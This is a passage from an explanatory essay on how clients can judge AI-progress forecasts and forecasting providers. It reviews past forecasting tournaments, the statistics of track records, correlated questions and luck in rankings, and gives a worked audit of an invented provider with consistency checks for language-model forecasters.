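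The same scenario projected revenue growth that was too slow. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025, but the real figure was about $20 billion. The gap had widened by September 2026. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. Three staff at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did especially well on Cybench and public concern, but did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they had overestimated progress.

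Todd found that the people who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly so. He suggests that when they predicted something within six months, listeners should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

### Experts and superforecasters

So far, people who know AI have generally been better at forecasting its progress. In Steinhardt's experiment, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself made the best-calibrated forecasts. Superforecasters working for Hypermind, a forecasting company, underestimated progress the most, according to Sarma and colleagues. A year into the experiment, machine-learning researchers' calibration had improved, while the superforecasters still expected too little progress. In the XPT, experts gave the four AI results about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did.

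Yet over all 38 XPT questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. If 100 participants were ranked by accuracy, the gap between the best and worst groups would be about seven places, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, and a typical one would have ranked about 97th.

The experts had no overall advantage partly because their climate technology forecasts, on both hydrogen and carbon capture, were further from the truth than those of superforecasters. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better for AI but worse for climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore come partly from a general confidence in their own field, as well as from knowledge of it.

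The difference had narrowed by the time LEAP began. In late 2025, experts and superforecasters on the panel gave similar answers to most questions, and where they disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress on some questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their forecast for when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours was two years earlier than the experts' forecast. Their median forecast for when the panel would agree that AGI exists was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

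LEAP also asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2033. In July 2026, five months after publishing those answers, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters' score. Matching the score falls short of beating it, but all three dates now look late. The superforecasters were the closest, perhaps because they know forecasting well.

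Todd still counts superforecasters and the public as the groups that underestimated AI most over the past eighteen months. A client should therefore ask how accurate a provider's forecasters have been on recent AI questions, since being a "superforecaster" or an "AI expert" does not by itself show that someone forecasts AI well.

### Forecasters against simple baselines

In the XPT, the institute compared forecasters with two baselines. "No change" repeats the latest known figure, and trend extrapolation continues the recent rate of change. Individual forecasters did not beat either baseline. Many of the questions favoured the baselines because they asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

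The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, by about the gap between the 16th best and the 50th best of 100 forecasters. There is weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of no change, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. A client who pays for a panel on a slow-moving subject may therefore get forecasts little better than those from extending the past trend.

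For AI itself, forecasting "no change" usually works poorly. On OSWorld, it would have been off by 48 points, compared with 13 for the AI Digest's median forecast. On Cybench, the errors would have been 47 and 20 points. The median forecast was more accurate than "no change" on all five benchmarks and on revenue. On public concern, however, "no change" was off by about 0.2 percentage points and the median forecast by about 1.4. Respondents had expected public opinion to shift with the technology, but it hardly changed.

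Trend extrapolation is harder to beat, but its results depend on which trend is chosen. When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. If time horizons doubled every seven months, the long-run rate, the figure on 31 December would be about 3.4 hours, which matches the median expert's forecast. If they doubled every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, it would be about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's figure of 6. Both rates come from METR's data on 50% time horizons, and 80% time horizons may grow at a different rate. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their median forecast implied that the faster recent trend would not last. Within three weeks of the survey opening, a single model raised the best 80% time horizon to 3.1 hours.

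Extending older trends has recently underestimated progress on other measures too. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Todd says he did not know in early 2025 whether the faster trend would continue, and often chose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one. He now thinks he should also have given more weight to further acceleration.

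For ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's simple straight-line trend was more accurate than the panel, and was only a few months late. The panel's question, about beating the superforecasters, was somewhat harder, but even the earliest group median was more than a year later than the date the trend gave.

### Does a nearer deadline help?

AI forecasts over shorter periods have not consistently been more accurate. Prieto found no clear difference between Metaculus questions that resolved within a year of closing and those that took about two years. The AI Digest's one-year forecasts were much better than the XPT's three-year forecasts. But LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro covered only about a year and failed within weeks, and the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem covered less than six months.

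These cases suggest that a forecast's accuracy depends as much on when a technical jump happens as on how far ahead the forecast looks. People who answered the AI Digest survey before o3 appeared gave FrontierMath forecasts that were far too low, while those who answered days or weeks later gave forecasts for the same date that were too high.

Forecasts that people can update look more accurate as the deadline approaches because forecasters have more information. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) had a final median forecast of 95%, and the result was 94.8%. The question stayed open from December 2021 until it resolved on 1 January 2025, so the last forecasters could look up the published scores. Participants in the XPT, who answered in 2022, had given the MATH result a probability of only 9% or 21%.

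Nobody has yet scored a large set of AI forecasts that used current methods and looked five or more years ahead. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

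## How much a track record can prove

The forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 may still be well calibrated despite the September proof, since about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. A client who dropped any provider that gave a low probability to something that then happened would eventually drop all the good ones. The proof can still help a client choose between two providers.

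### What one result is worth

Suppose a rival had given the event a 25% chance, five times the first provider's figure (25 ÷ 5). The client multiplies its earlier odds that the rival is right by this number, called the likelihood ratio. If the client had thought the two providers equally likely to be right, the odds are now 5 to 1 in the rival's favour, or 83%. If a long record had led the client to favour the first provider 4 to 1, the odds are now 5 to 4 in the rival's favour, or 56%.

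If no problem had been solved that year, the ratio would have favoured the first provider, but only by 95 ÷ 75, or 1.27. It takes about seven such years to offset one year in which the event happens. A provider who gives higher chances to rare events will therefore look slightly worse in most years and much better in a few, so a short record can easily fail to show what that provider is good at.

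For several independent events, the client multiplies the ratios together or, equivalently, adds the differences in log score. As MacKay explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the log score is the only score that gives the same result whether independent events are scored one by one or all together. Here the first provider's log penalty is 3.00 and the rival's is 1.39. The gap of 1.61 is the natural logarithm of 5. If two providers' total penalties on the same independent questions differ by 3, the evidence favours the one with the lower total by about 20 to 1.

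### How many outcomes a verdict needs

The insurer's provider gave ten events a 60% chance, and seven of them happened. If 60% was exactly right, seven or more would still happen 38% of the time. The provider's full record of forty forecasts is not much more conclusive. The probabilities add up to 19 expected events, and 22 happened, but even if every probability was right, a gap of at least three in either direction would occur about 30% of the time.

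To find out how many forecasts would be enough, the client has to choose two risks. One is the risk of condemning a provider whose 60% is right, which analysts usually set at 5%. The other is the risk of missing a real error. Analysts often accept a 20% risk of that, which they call 80% power. If p is the stated probability and q is the true frequency, the number of independent questions is roughly:

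n = [(1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − p)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single yes/no outcome. For a stated 60% and a true 70%, the steps are:

1. √(0.6 × 0.4) is 0.490, and 1.96 times that is 0.960.
2. √(0.7 × 0.3) is 0.458, and 0.84 times that is 0.385.
3. The sum is 1.345. Dividing by the gap of 0.1 gives 13.45.
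4. The square of 13.45 is about 181.

So the client needs about 180 questions, all forecast at 60%. It would then reject the 60% figure if more than about 67% or fewer than about 53% of the events happened. The insurer's provider has ten forecasts at 60%, so if its mix of probabilities stayed the same, its full record would have to be eighteen times as large to include 180.

The formula assumes that the client is testing a stated number. Comparing two measured frequencies takes more data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses a formula for that case, under which distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 questions per model.

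A client can learn faster by comparing two providers' scores on the same questions, because every forecast counts, whatever its probability. But a moderately worse forecaster can still win by luck. If every event has a true chance of 50%, being always 10 points off worsens a forecaster's Brier score by 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by 0.1. MacKay calculates that this forecaster beats someone who knows the true chances 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400.

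Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reports a simulation with more varied probabilities. A forecaster whose answers were off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests. With 100 questions, a standard statistical test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* puts the number of questions needed to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones at about 100. That number is reasonable for finding exceptional people in a crowd but too small for choosing between two good providers.

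MacKay offers a simple rule for judging whether one forecaster beat another by luck. If their probabilities typically differ by 10 points, a difference of 0.02 or less in their average Brier scores over 100 questions could plausibly be luck. He applied a version of the rule to a World Cup forecasting tournament he had won in his mathematics department. He had finished 0.002 ahead of a colleague who copied the bookmakers' odds, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

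The latest contest between people and AI systems has the same problem. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that Metaculus' ten professionals beat a team of ten bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. This does not show that they are equal, because that percentage implies that the results are consistent with either team being better by up to about 6 points. The contest can therefore detect a large gap, such as the professionals' 20-point lead in mid-2025, but not a small one.

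### When one AI model settles many questions

All these figures are valid only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. If AI progress stalls, the insurer's METR question will resolve no, its engineers will still write most of the code, and its outsourcing firms will have less reason to cut prices. A provider who wrongly expects a stall will get all three wrong because of one mistake.

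Correlation measures this on a scale where 0 means that one answer carries no information about another, and 1 means that all the answers are the same. At a correlation of 0.2, if two events each have a 60% chance and one of them happens, the chance of the other rises to 68%. This seems a weak link, but it removes most of the information in a large group of questions:

effective number = number of questions ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

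A group of 20 questions with a correlation of 0.2 provides about as much evidence as four independent questions, because 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 20 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 4. If 180 independent questions would be enough, a forecaster needs 180 × 4.8 = 864 correlated ones, which would fill 44 groups. The outcomes in each group must also depend on a different cause, such as a different technology or period.

| Stated probability | True frequency | Independent questions needed | Needed in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2 |
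| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 65% | about 740 | about 3,550 |
| 60% | 70% | about 180 | about 860 |
| 60% | 80% | about 42 | about 200 |
| 90% | 80% | about 85 | about 410 |
| 5% | 10% | about 185 | about 890 |

Adding questions to a correlated group soon provides almost no new information. A thousand questions with a correlation of 0.2 between them provide about as much information as five independent questions. A provider that advertises thousands of resolved forecasts about one year of AI progress may therefore have proved less than one with 200 forecasts about unrelated subjects.

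People who test AI models face the same difficulty when a test has several questions about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction that depends on how closely related the answers about each passage are. The questions about a passage count as one observation if their answers always agree, as separate observations if their answers are unrelated, and as something in between otherwise.

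Questions that are worded differently may still not have independent outcomes. Bosse and colleagues compared pairs of their AI-written questions within each topic and rated only 2% of the pairs as quite similar. But 121 of the 1,499 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one ceasefire or breakdown in talks could decide many of those.

### The four AI results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

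The XPT's four AI results, to which the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, show how much depends on this.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four results are independent, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. The evidence then favours the experts by about 65 to 1.

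Nearly every superforecaster would have changed their MMLU forecast after learning the MATH score, so the ratios for the four results can't simply be multiplied as if the results were independent. If all four results came from one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, only one ratio counts, and it is between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, depending on which result represents the surprise. If the four carry as much information as two independent results, the combined ratio is about 8 to 1.

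A client who had trusted superforecasters over experts by 4 to 1, because of the superforecasters' record in geopolitics, would now favour the experts by 16 to 1 if the four results were independent. If the results counted as a single surprise, the client would still trust the superforecasters at least as much as the experts. Treating them as a single surprise is much more accurate, because the same kind of model produced all four. Even 4 to 1 may be generous to the experts, who had no overall advantage in the tournament.

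The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but so far it has not.

### One shared surprise or a faulty method?

Forecasters disagree about what the missed forecasts about AI mean. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts see no problem to explain, because good forecasters are sometimes wrong and AI abilities rise together. In their view, the long list of underestimates from 2022 to 2026 may be one large correlated miss. Others think the usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly, does not work for AI. They suspect that people do better by reasoning from a big idea, such as the scaling laws that relate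 an AI model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

Several results suggest that the method is sound. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the timing of the 32 milestones in an earlier survey of AI experts "just right" overall, though its author admits that the grading was subjective. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed the AI Digest's forecasts. The median forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect so far on employment and economic output. A method that always failed for AI should not have produced these successes. If one surprise does explain the misses, a client who abandons the method because of them is overreacting to a single observation.

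A single surprise can spoil every forecast made before it, but forecasters could learn between rounds. Later forecasts start from the new level, so they should miss in both directions. Instead, forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, in the XPT in 2022, and on LEAP's programming and mathematics questions in 2025. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a single surprise. If each round were independent and equally likely to miss in either direction, all three would come out too low one time in eight. This suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, but it is far from conclusive, particularly as the count leaves out the AI Digest's more accurate survey.

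There is also a plausible way the method could keep failing. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubled every year for six years and then quadrupled in each of the next two. Its average growth over the eight years is a factor of 2.4 a year. A forecaster who starts from that base rate and raises it slightly might predict 2.6. If the measure quadruples again, the average rises only to 2.5. The forecasts will therefore stay too low for as long as the faster growth lasts, even though the forecaster updates after each miss.

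Todd says he made a related mistake in his own forecasts by overlooking how steady progress on a logarithmic scale shows up in benchmark scores. He also had a habit of forecasting a point between the old trend and the new one. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. This is one person's judgement of his own record, but it suggests that forecasters' errors come more from which part of the past they use, and how they extend it, than from starting with the past.

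There is slightly more evidence for a fault of this kind than against it, but that doesn't mean a client should simply raise every forecast about AI. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecasting system told to assume rapid progress gives higher numbers for all AI questions without working out what rapid progress would imply for each.

### Results that would separate the two sides

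If one shared surprise caused the misses, new rounds of forecasts should come out too low about half the time. If the method is faulty, they should come out too low more often while AI keeps accelerating, say 90% of the time. Each round that is too low then multiplies the odds in favour of a faulty method by 1.8 (90 ÷ 50), and each round that is not too low divides those odds by 5 (50 ÷ 10). Four low rounds in a row would favour a faulty method by about 10 to 1, and one high round after that would reduce the odds to about 2 to 1.

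A new round of forecasts must cover a new period to count as separate evidence. LEAP's many forecasts for the end of 2026 all depend on the same year of AI progress, so together they count as little more than one round. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends changing both the date when people make their forecasts and the date when the questions resolve, because otherwise the same hidden event can affect both rounds.

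If AI progress slowed, cautious forecasters would look good whether or not their method had improved. A more informative test would compare forecasters who start from long-run rates with those who extend recent trends, on the same questions, through fast and slow periods. LEAP may allow this. Its superforecasters disagreed widely about the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), and a quarter of them expected a best score of at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate people on such questions and see what else they believe. If the same people lead in several rounds and share a method, the method probably explains their success, but luck is the better explanation if the leaders change every time.

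The XPT question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists could also shift opinion in 2030. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1. A no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which would do little to settle the dispute.

### How choosing the best provider rewards luck

Clients usually call the company at the top of a ranking rather than compare two providers they picked in advance, which makes luck more important. Suppose twenty equally skilled providers answer the same 100 questions, and their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points. Luck alone would typically put the top-ranked provider about 0.026 ahead of the bottom-ranked one on the Brier score. That is more than the 0.02 in MacKay's rule, which is meant for two forecasters chosen beforehand.

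Statistical tests have the same weakness. If each of the twenty providers has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of providers, so that each has to pass a test it would have only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck. *evalci* applies a refined version of this correction to every pair of models in a comparison, including pairs the user might prefer not to report.

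In a large contest, the winner may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

The reason is that the best forecasters all give close to the true probabilities, so their scores are nearly the same. Contestants with errors of about 10 points do worse on average, but their scores vary more. There are so many of them that a few will happen to err in the direction of the outcome on most questions, and one of those few wins. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters did win more often, though still less reliably than one might expect.

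Aldous' model assumes that contestants make unrelated errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong on the same questions. Selection has also worked better in practice than his simulation suggests, since the original superforecasters stayed accurate after the organisers picked them. Their later results are much better evidence of skill than the results that got them selected.

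A forecaster can also win a contest by betting boldly on one cause that affects many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a system that forecasts American politics before a presidential election. An honest system averages over both possible winners, while a gambler assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly. The gambler has about an even chance of an excellent score and otherwise gets a terrible one. If many gamblers enter, one of them will probably come first. On AI questions, a provider could do the same by assuming rapid progress in every answer. Such a provider would have looked brilliant in 2026, but nobody could tell from that year's record whether it had understood AI or made one lucky bet.

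Profits are even easier to select after the fact. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That takes nearly sixteen doublings. If a million people each staked $35 on sixteen fair coin tosses, doubling their money with each win, about fifteen of them would end with $2.3 million, and nobody would write about the others. The developer may well have skill, particularly if the money came from hundreds of small, unrelated bets, but the final sum alone cannot show that. Astral Codex Ten noted that luck could also explain another founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, but was more inclined to believe the claim because the company also reported similar success on two prediction markets.

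A client who picks the top-ranked provider can expect a smaller advantage than the ranking shows. If luck and skill contribute equally to the spread of scores, about half of that provider's lead over the average will last. A lead of 0.02 would then shrink to about 0.01, and confirming the smaller lead would take several hundred more independent questions.

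## How a client can check a provider

A client can learn more from a provider's complete file of past forecasts, and from running a small test during the contract, than from rankings or advertisements. Rankings partly reflect luck, and providers choose which results to advertise. The client should request the file before buying.

### Before buying: the complete file

A client can ask for a table with one row for every AI question the provider has ever forecast. Each row should include the question's full wording and resolution criteria, every probability with the date the provider gave it, the deadline, and the status (resolved, open or annulled). It should also show how far ahead each forecast was made and the kind of indicator, such as a benchmark score, a price or the use of AI at work.

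Advertised claims cannot replace this file. Good Judgment says its forecasters identify likely outcomes hundreds of days before others "in some cases". Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2024) credits the method behind the company with increasing accuracy by "up to" 85%. Both phrases describe the best results, but a client is more likely to get results near the average.

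Anything missing from the file can make a provider look better than it is.

| What is missing | How the omission can flatter the provider |
| --- | --- |
| Dates of forecasts | A 95% forecast made the day after the news looks as good as one made a year earlier. |
| Annulled questions | The provider can drop questions on which it was heading for a miss. |
| Open questions | Events that happen early count at once, while those that never happen count only at the deadline. This favours a provider whose probabilities are too high. |
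| Results by horizon | Easy questions due next month outweigh hard ones due in two years. |
| Results by type of indicator | Good forecasts of benchmark scores make up for bad forecasts of prices. |
| Earlier teams or versions of an AI system | The provider keeps the record of whichever did best. |
| Work for private clients | The provider publishes only the forecasts that turned out well. |

A good overall score can hide poor long-range forecasts. Suppose a provider has made 90 forecasts due within a month, with an average Brier score of 0.08, and ten due in two years, with an average of 0.30. Its overall average is a respectable 0.10, but its two-year forecasts did worse than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The overall average would therefore mislead a client who wants a two-year forecast.

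The file should also include the ruling on each question, because some events come close to meeting a question's terms but don't count. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models. A provider that had given a high probability on a similar question could still present the suspension as a success in a brochure.

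Some exclusions are reasonable if the provider explains them. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* left out four of 45 yes/no questions because they had little to do with the pace of AI progress. It listed all four, including one about whether a particular bot would win a tournament, so a reader who disagrees can add them back.

A provider that has promised other clients confidentiality can remove names from the questions, or let an outside auditor confirm how many questions were withheld and how the forecasts on them scored. If it refuses both, the client should treat it as a provider without a record.

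Dates in a provider's own spreadsheet are easy to change. *We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes that forecasters keep their AGI forecasts in public files that preserve every old version, with a reason for each change. The same system would work for other forecasts. A provider that must keep its forecasts secret can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the forecasts since the hash was published.

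### During the contract

The insurer will not know the answer to its METR question until January 2028, so it adds questions on the same subject that resolve sooner. For example, it asks whether METR will publish an 80% time horizon of at least 5 hours by the end of September 2026, and whether AI will write at least a tenth of the changes to the claims software in the last quarter of the year. The answers can show early on that the provider has misunderstood the subject, but not how good it is at twenty-month forecasts.

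The insurer writes down a baseline forecast for each question on the day the provider answers, because it can always find a trend that fits once the outcome is known. For a few dollars, it can also record an AI forecasting system's answer, which an expensive human panel ought to beat.

The employee who will use the forecast writes down a guess before seeing the provider's answer. People who read the forecast first tend to move their own estimates towards it, and may later believe they thought so all along. If the guesses are as accurate as the forecasts, the insurer has paid for reassurance but gained no accuracy. The insurer and the provider also agree at the start who will judge the outcomes, on terms like those for the METR question.

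### After the questions resolve

The insurer scores the provider, the baseline and its own guesses on the same questions, using forecasts made on the same day. It then reads the provider's written reasons for the largest misses.

When a forecast misses, the most useful check for a client is whether the provider could have found better information at the time. The AI Digest's respondents could have on Cybench, where they started from an outdated best score, but people who forecast FrontierMath scores before OpenAI announced o3 had no newer figure to find. A forecast can also miss because the forecaster misread the question, as some LEAP panelists did.

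The insurer should also read the reasons given for a few successful forecasts. Almost any argument looks foolish once the outcome has contradicted it, and some correct forecasts rest on bad arguments.

### A one-page audit

Larkfield is an invented provider that has worked for the insurer for a year. It proposes a renewal and cites a Brier score of 0.05 on the insurer's AI questions. The insurer's own log contains twelve such questions. The baseline is a rule that assigns a 90% probability to "yes" if the current situation or trend points that way, and 10% otherwise.

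| | Question | Months ahead | Larkfield | Baseline | Insurer's guess | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Will the best score on a coding benchmark pass 80%? | 3 | 85% | 90% | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Will the best score on a mathematics benchmark pass 60%? | 3 | 80% | 90% | 60% | Yes |
| 3 | Will the best 80% time horizon pass 4 hours? | 4 | 70% | 90% | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | Will a named AI company release a new model? | 2 | 90% | 90% | 80% | Yes |
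| 5 | Will a freely downloadable model lead a named ranking? | 4 | 10% | 10% | 20% | No |
| 6 | Will a regulator ban a named coding tool? | 6 | 5% | 10% | 10% | No |
| 7 | Will the price of a named AI service halve? | 6 | 60% | 10% | 50% | Yes |
| 8 | Will a named bank report that AI writes half its code? | 12 | 70% | 10% | 40% | No |
| 9 | Will a named outsourcing firm cut its rates by 15%? | 12 | 65% | 10% | 30% | No |
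| 10 | Will AI handle a quarter of a named firm's support requests? | 12 | 30% | 10% | 35% | Yes |
| 11 | Will the best score on a reasoning benchmark pass 90%? | 12 | 75% | 90% | 60% | Annulled |
| 12 | Will the best 80% time horizon pass 40 hours? | 24 | 40% | 10% | 25% | Open |

The Brier scores are as follows.

| Questions | Larkfield | Baseline | Insurer's guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7, due within six months | 0.048 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
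| 8 to 10, due after a year | 0.468 | 0.277 | 0.224 |
| All ten resolved questions | 0.174 | 0.170 | 0.151 |

The audit shows that Larkfield's 0.05 is correct for the first seven questions but leaves out three that have since resolved. On all ten, Larkfield did about as well as the simple rule and slightly worse than the insurer's employee. If the annulled question had counted, Larkfield's average would still have been well above 0.05, at 0.164 if the answer had been yes and 0.209 if it had been no.

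In its written reasons for questions 8 and 9, Larkfield assumed that companies would adopt AI as soon as benchmark scores rose. For question 10, it overlooked a figure the firm had published a month earlier, showing that AI already handled a fifth of requests. The assumption about adoption matters most to the insurer, because Larkfield may also have relied on it when forecasting cheaper maintenance offers.

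The audit does not establish that Larkfield is bad at one-year forecasts. If its probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the less likely outcome would occur on all three about 3% of the time (0.30 × 0.35 × 0.30). If questions 8 and 9 are linked, so that the less likely outcome occurs on both or neither, the figure is nearer 9%. The insurer also chose this group of questions after seeing the results. All three concern business rather than benchmarks, so the audit cannot separate the effect of horizon from that of subject.

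Larkfield's good short-range score is also fragile, because without question 7 the baseline wins by 0.010 to 0.029. The insurer could reasonably renew for six months at a lower price and ask for ten new one-year forecasts, half about benchmarks and half about prices.

### Checks that need no outcome

Some errors are visible as soon as the provider answers, because its probabilities contradict each other.

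| Check | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100%. | 40% that METR publishes a 40-hour estimate by the end of 2027, and 70% that it does not |
| A full set of alternatives adds up to 100%. | 35% for a best figure under 10 hours, 40% for 10 to 40 hours, and 40% for more |
| A later deadline or easier threshold is never less likely. | 40% by the end of 2027, but 35% by the end of 2028 |
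| The same question in different words gets the same answer. | 40% for "at least 40 hours", but 55% for "no less than 40 hours" |
| Conditional forecasts fit the overall forecast. | 50% for a cheaper offer with the METR result and 33% without it, but 55% overall |

The last example fails because the overall chance has to lie between the two conditional chances. If the METR result has a 40% chance, the overall chance should be about 40% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 33%).

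The client should send related questions some days apart or in new sessions, so that the provider cannot simply make the answers match. This works best with AI systems, since human forecasters will probably recognise a question they answered last week. Small differences do not matter. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) accepts that a sound forecaster may say 48% one time and 50% the next, and counts a failure only when the contradiction is about as large as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed more than half of the checks on opposites.

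Newer systems still give inconsistent probabilities. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 that could search the news. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models about share prices and calculated how much a gambler could win from each model's inconsistencies, whatever the shares did. One model gave probabilities of 40% and 38% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 82% to the two ranges combined. A gambler who bet at those odds on each separate range and against the combined one could not lose.

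The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. Irrelevant details in the question could raise the figure for the most consistent model about tenfold. *LLM-as-a-Prophet (2025)*, however, found that most models were already reliable when questions were reworded or logically related. Models differ so much that both findings may be right, so a client should test the system it intends to buy.

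Passing these checks does not make a forecast accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts are therefore consistent. Yuan and colleagues asked a language model without special training to reconcile the contradictory forecasts. It removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained to weigh the reasons behind each forecast removed most of the contradictions and improved the score by 9%. Because a provider can make its forecasts consistent without learning anything, the client should ask what changed in the reasoning.

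Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that contradictions between conditional and ordinary forecasts correlated strongly with Brier scores on both of their question sets (0.92 and 0.71). Contradictions between forecasts for a question and its opposite were a much less reliable guide, with correlations of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. They tested only a few models, all from 2024, but a client with time for one check should probably compare conditional forecasts with ordinary ones.

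### Updates that follow a pattern

A client can also check a provider's revisions before the outcome is known. If the client can predict that next month's forecast will be higher on average than this month's, the provider should already have raised this month's. So over many questions, the rises and falls should balance.

A steady drift in the forecast on a single question can be sensible. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening within twenty months, and its chance of happening in any given month, if it hasn't happened already, is always the same. After ten months without the event, the forecast should have fallen to about 23%. Most such forecasts drift downwards and the others jump to 100% when the event happens, so the average change is zero. The client should therefore look at all the provider's questions, including those where the event happened.

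Published AGI dates show why a few revisions in the same direction may not be drift. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Several of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later in 2025, and those two moved them earlier again in 2026.

A provider can also revise a forecast too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for this. The client squares each change in the forecast, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, and adds up the squares. For a rational forecaster who starts at probability p, the total should average p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a start of 40%. A forecast that moves from 40% to 60% and back twice, then drops to 0%, has a total of 0.32.

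One such path is weak evidence, so Augenblick and Rabin recommend reaching a combined total of at least 3 before using their main test. That takes about a dozen questions that start at 40%. They applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the forecasters' growing certainty justified. Two later papers use similar reasoning. *Martingale Score (2025)* tests whether language models stay too close to their first estimate, and *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales (2026)* uses revisions to test forecasts of whole distributions.

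### Forecasts due in ten years or never

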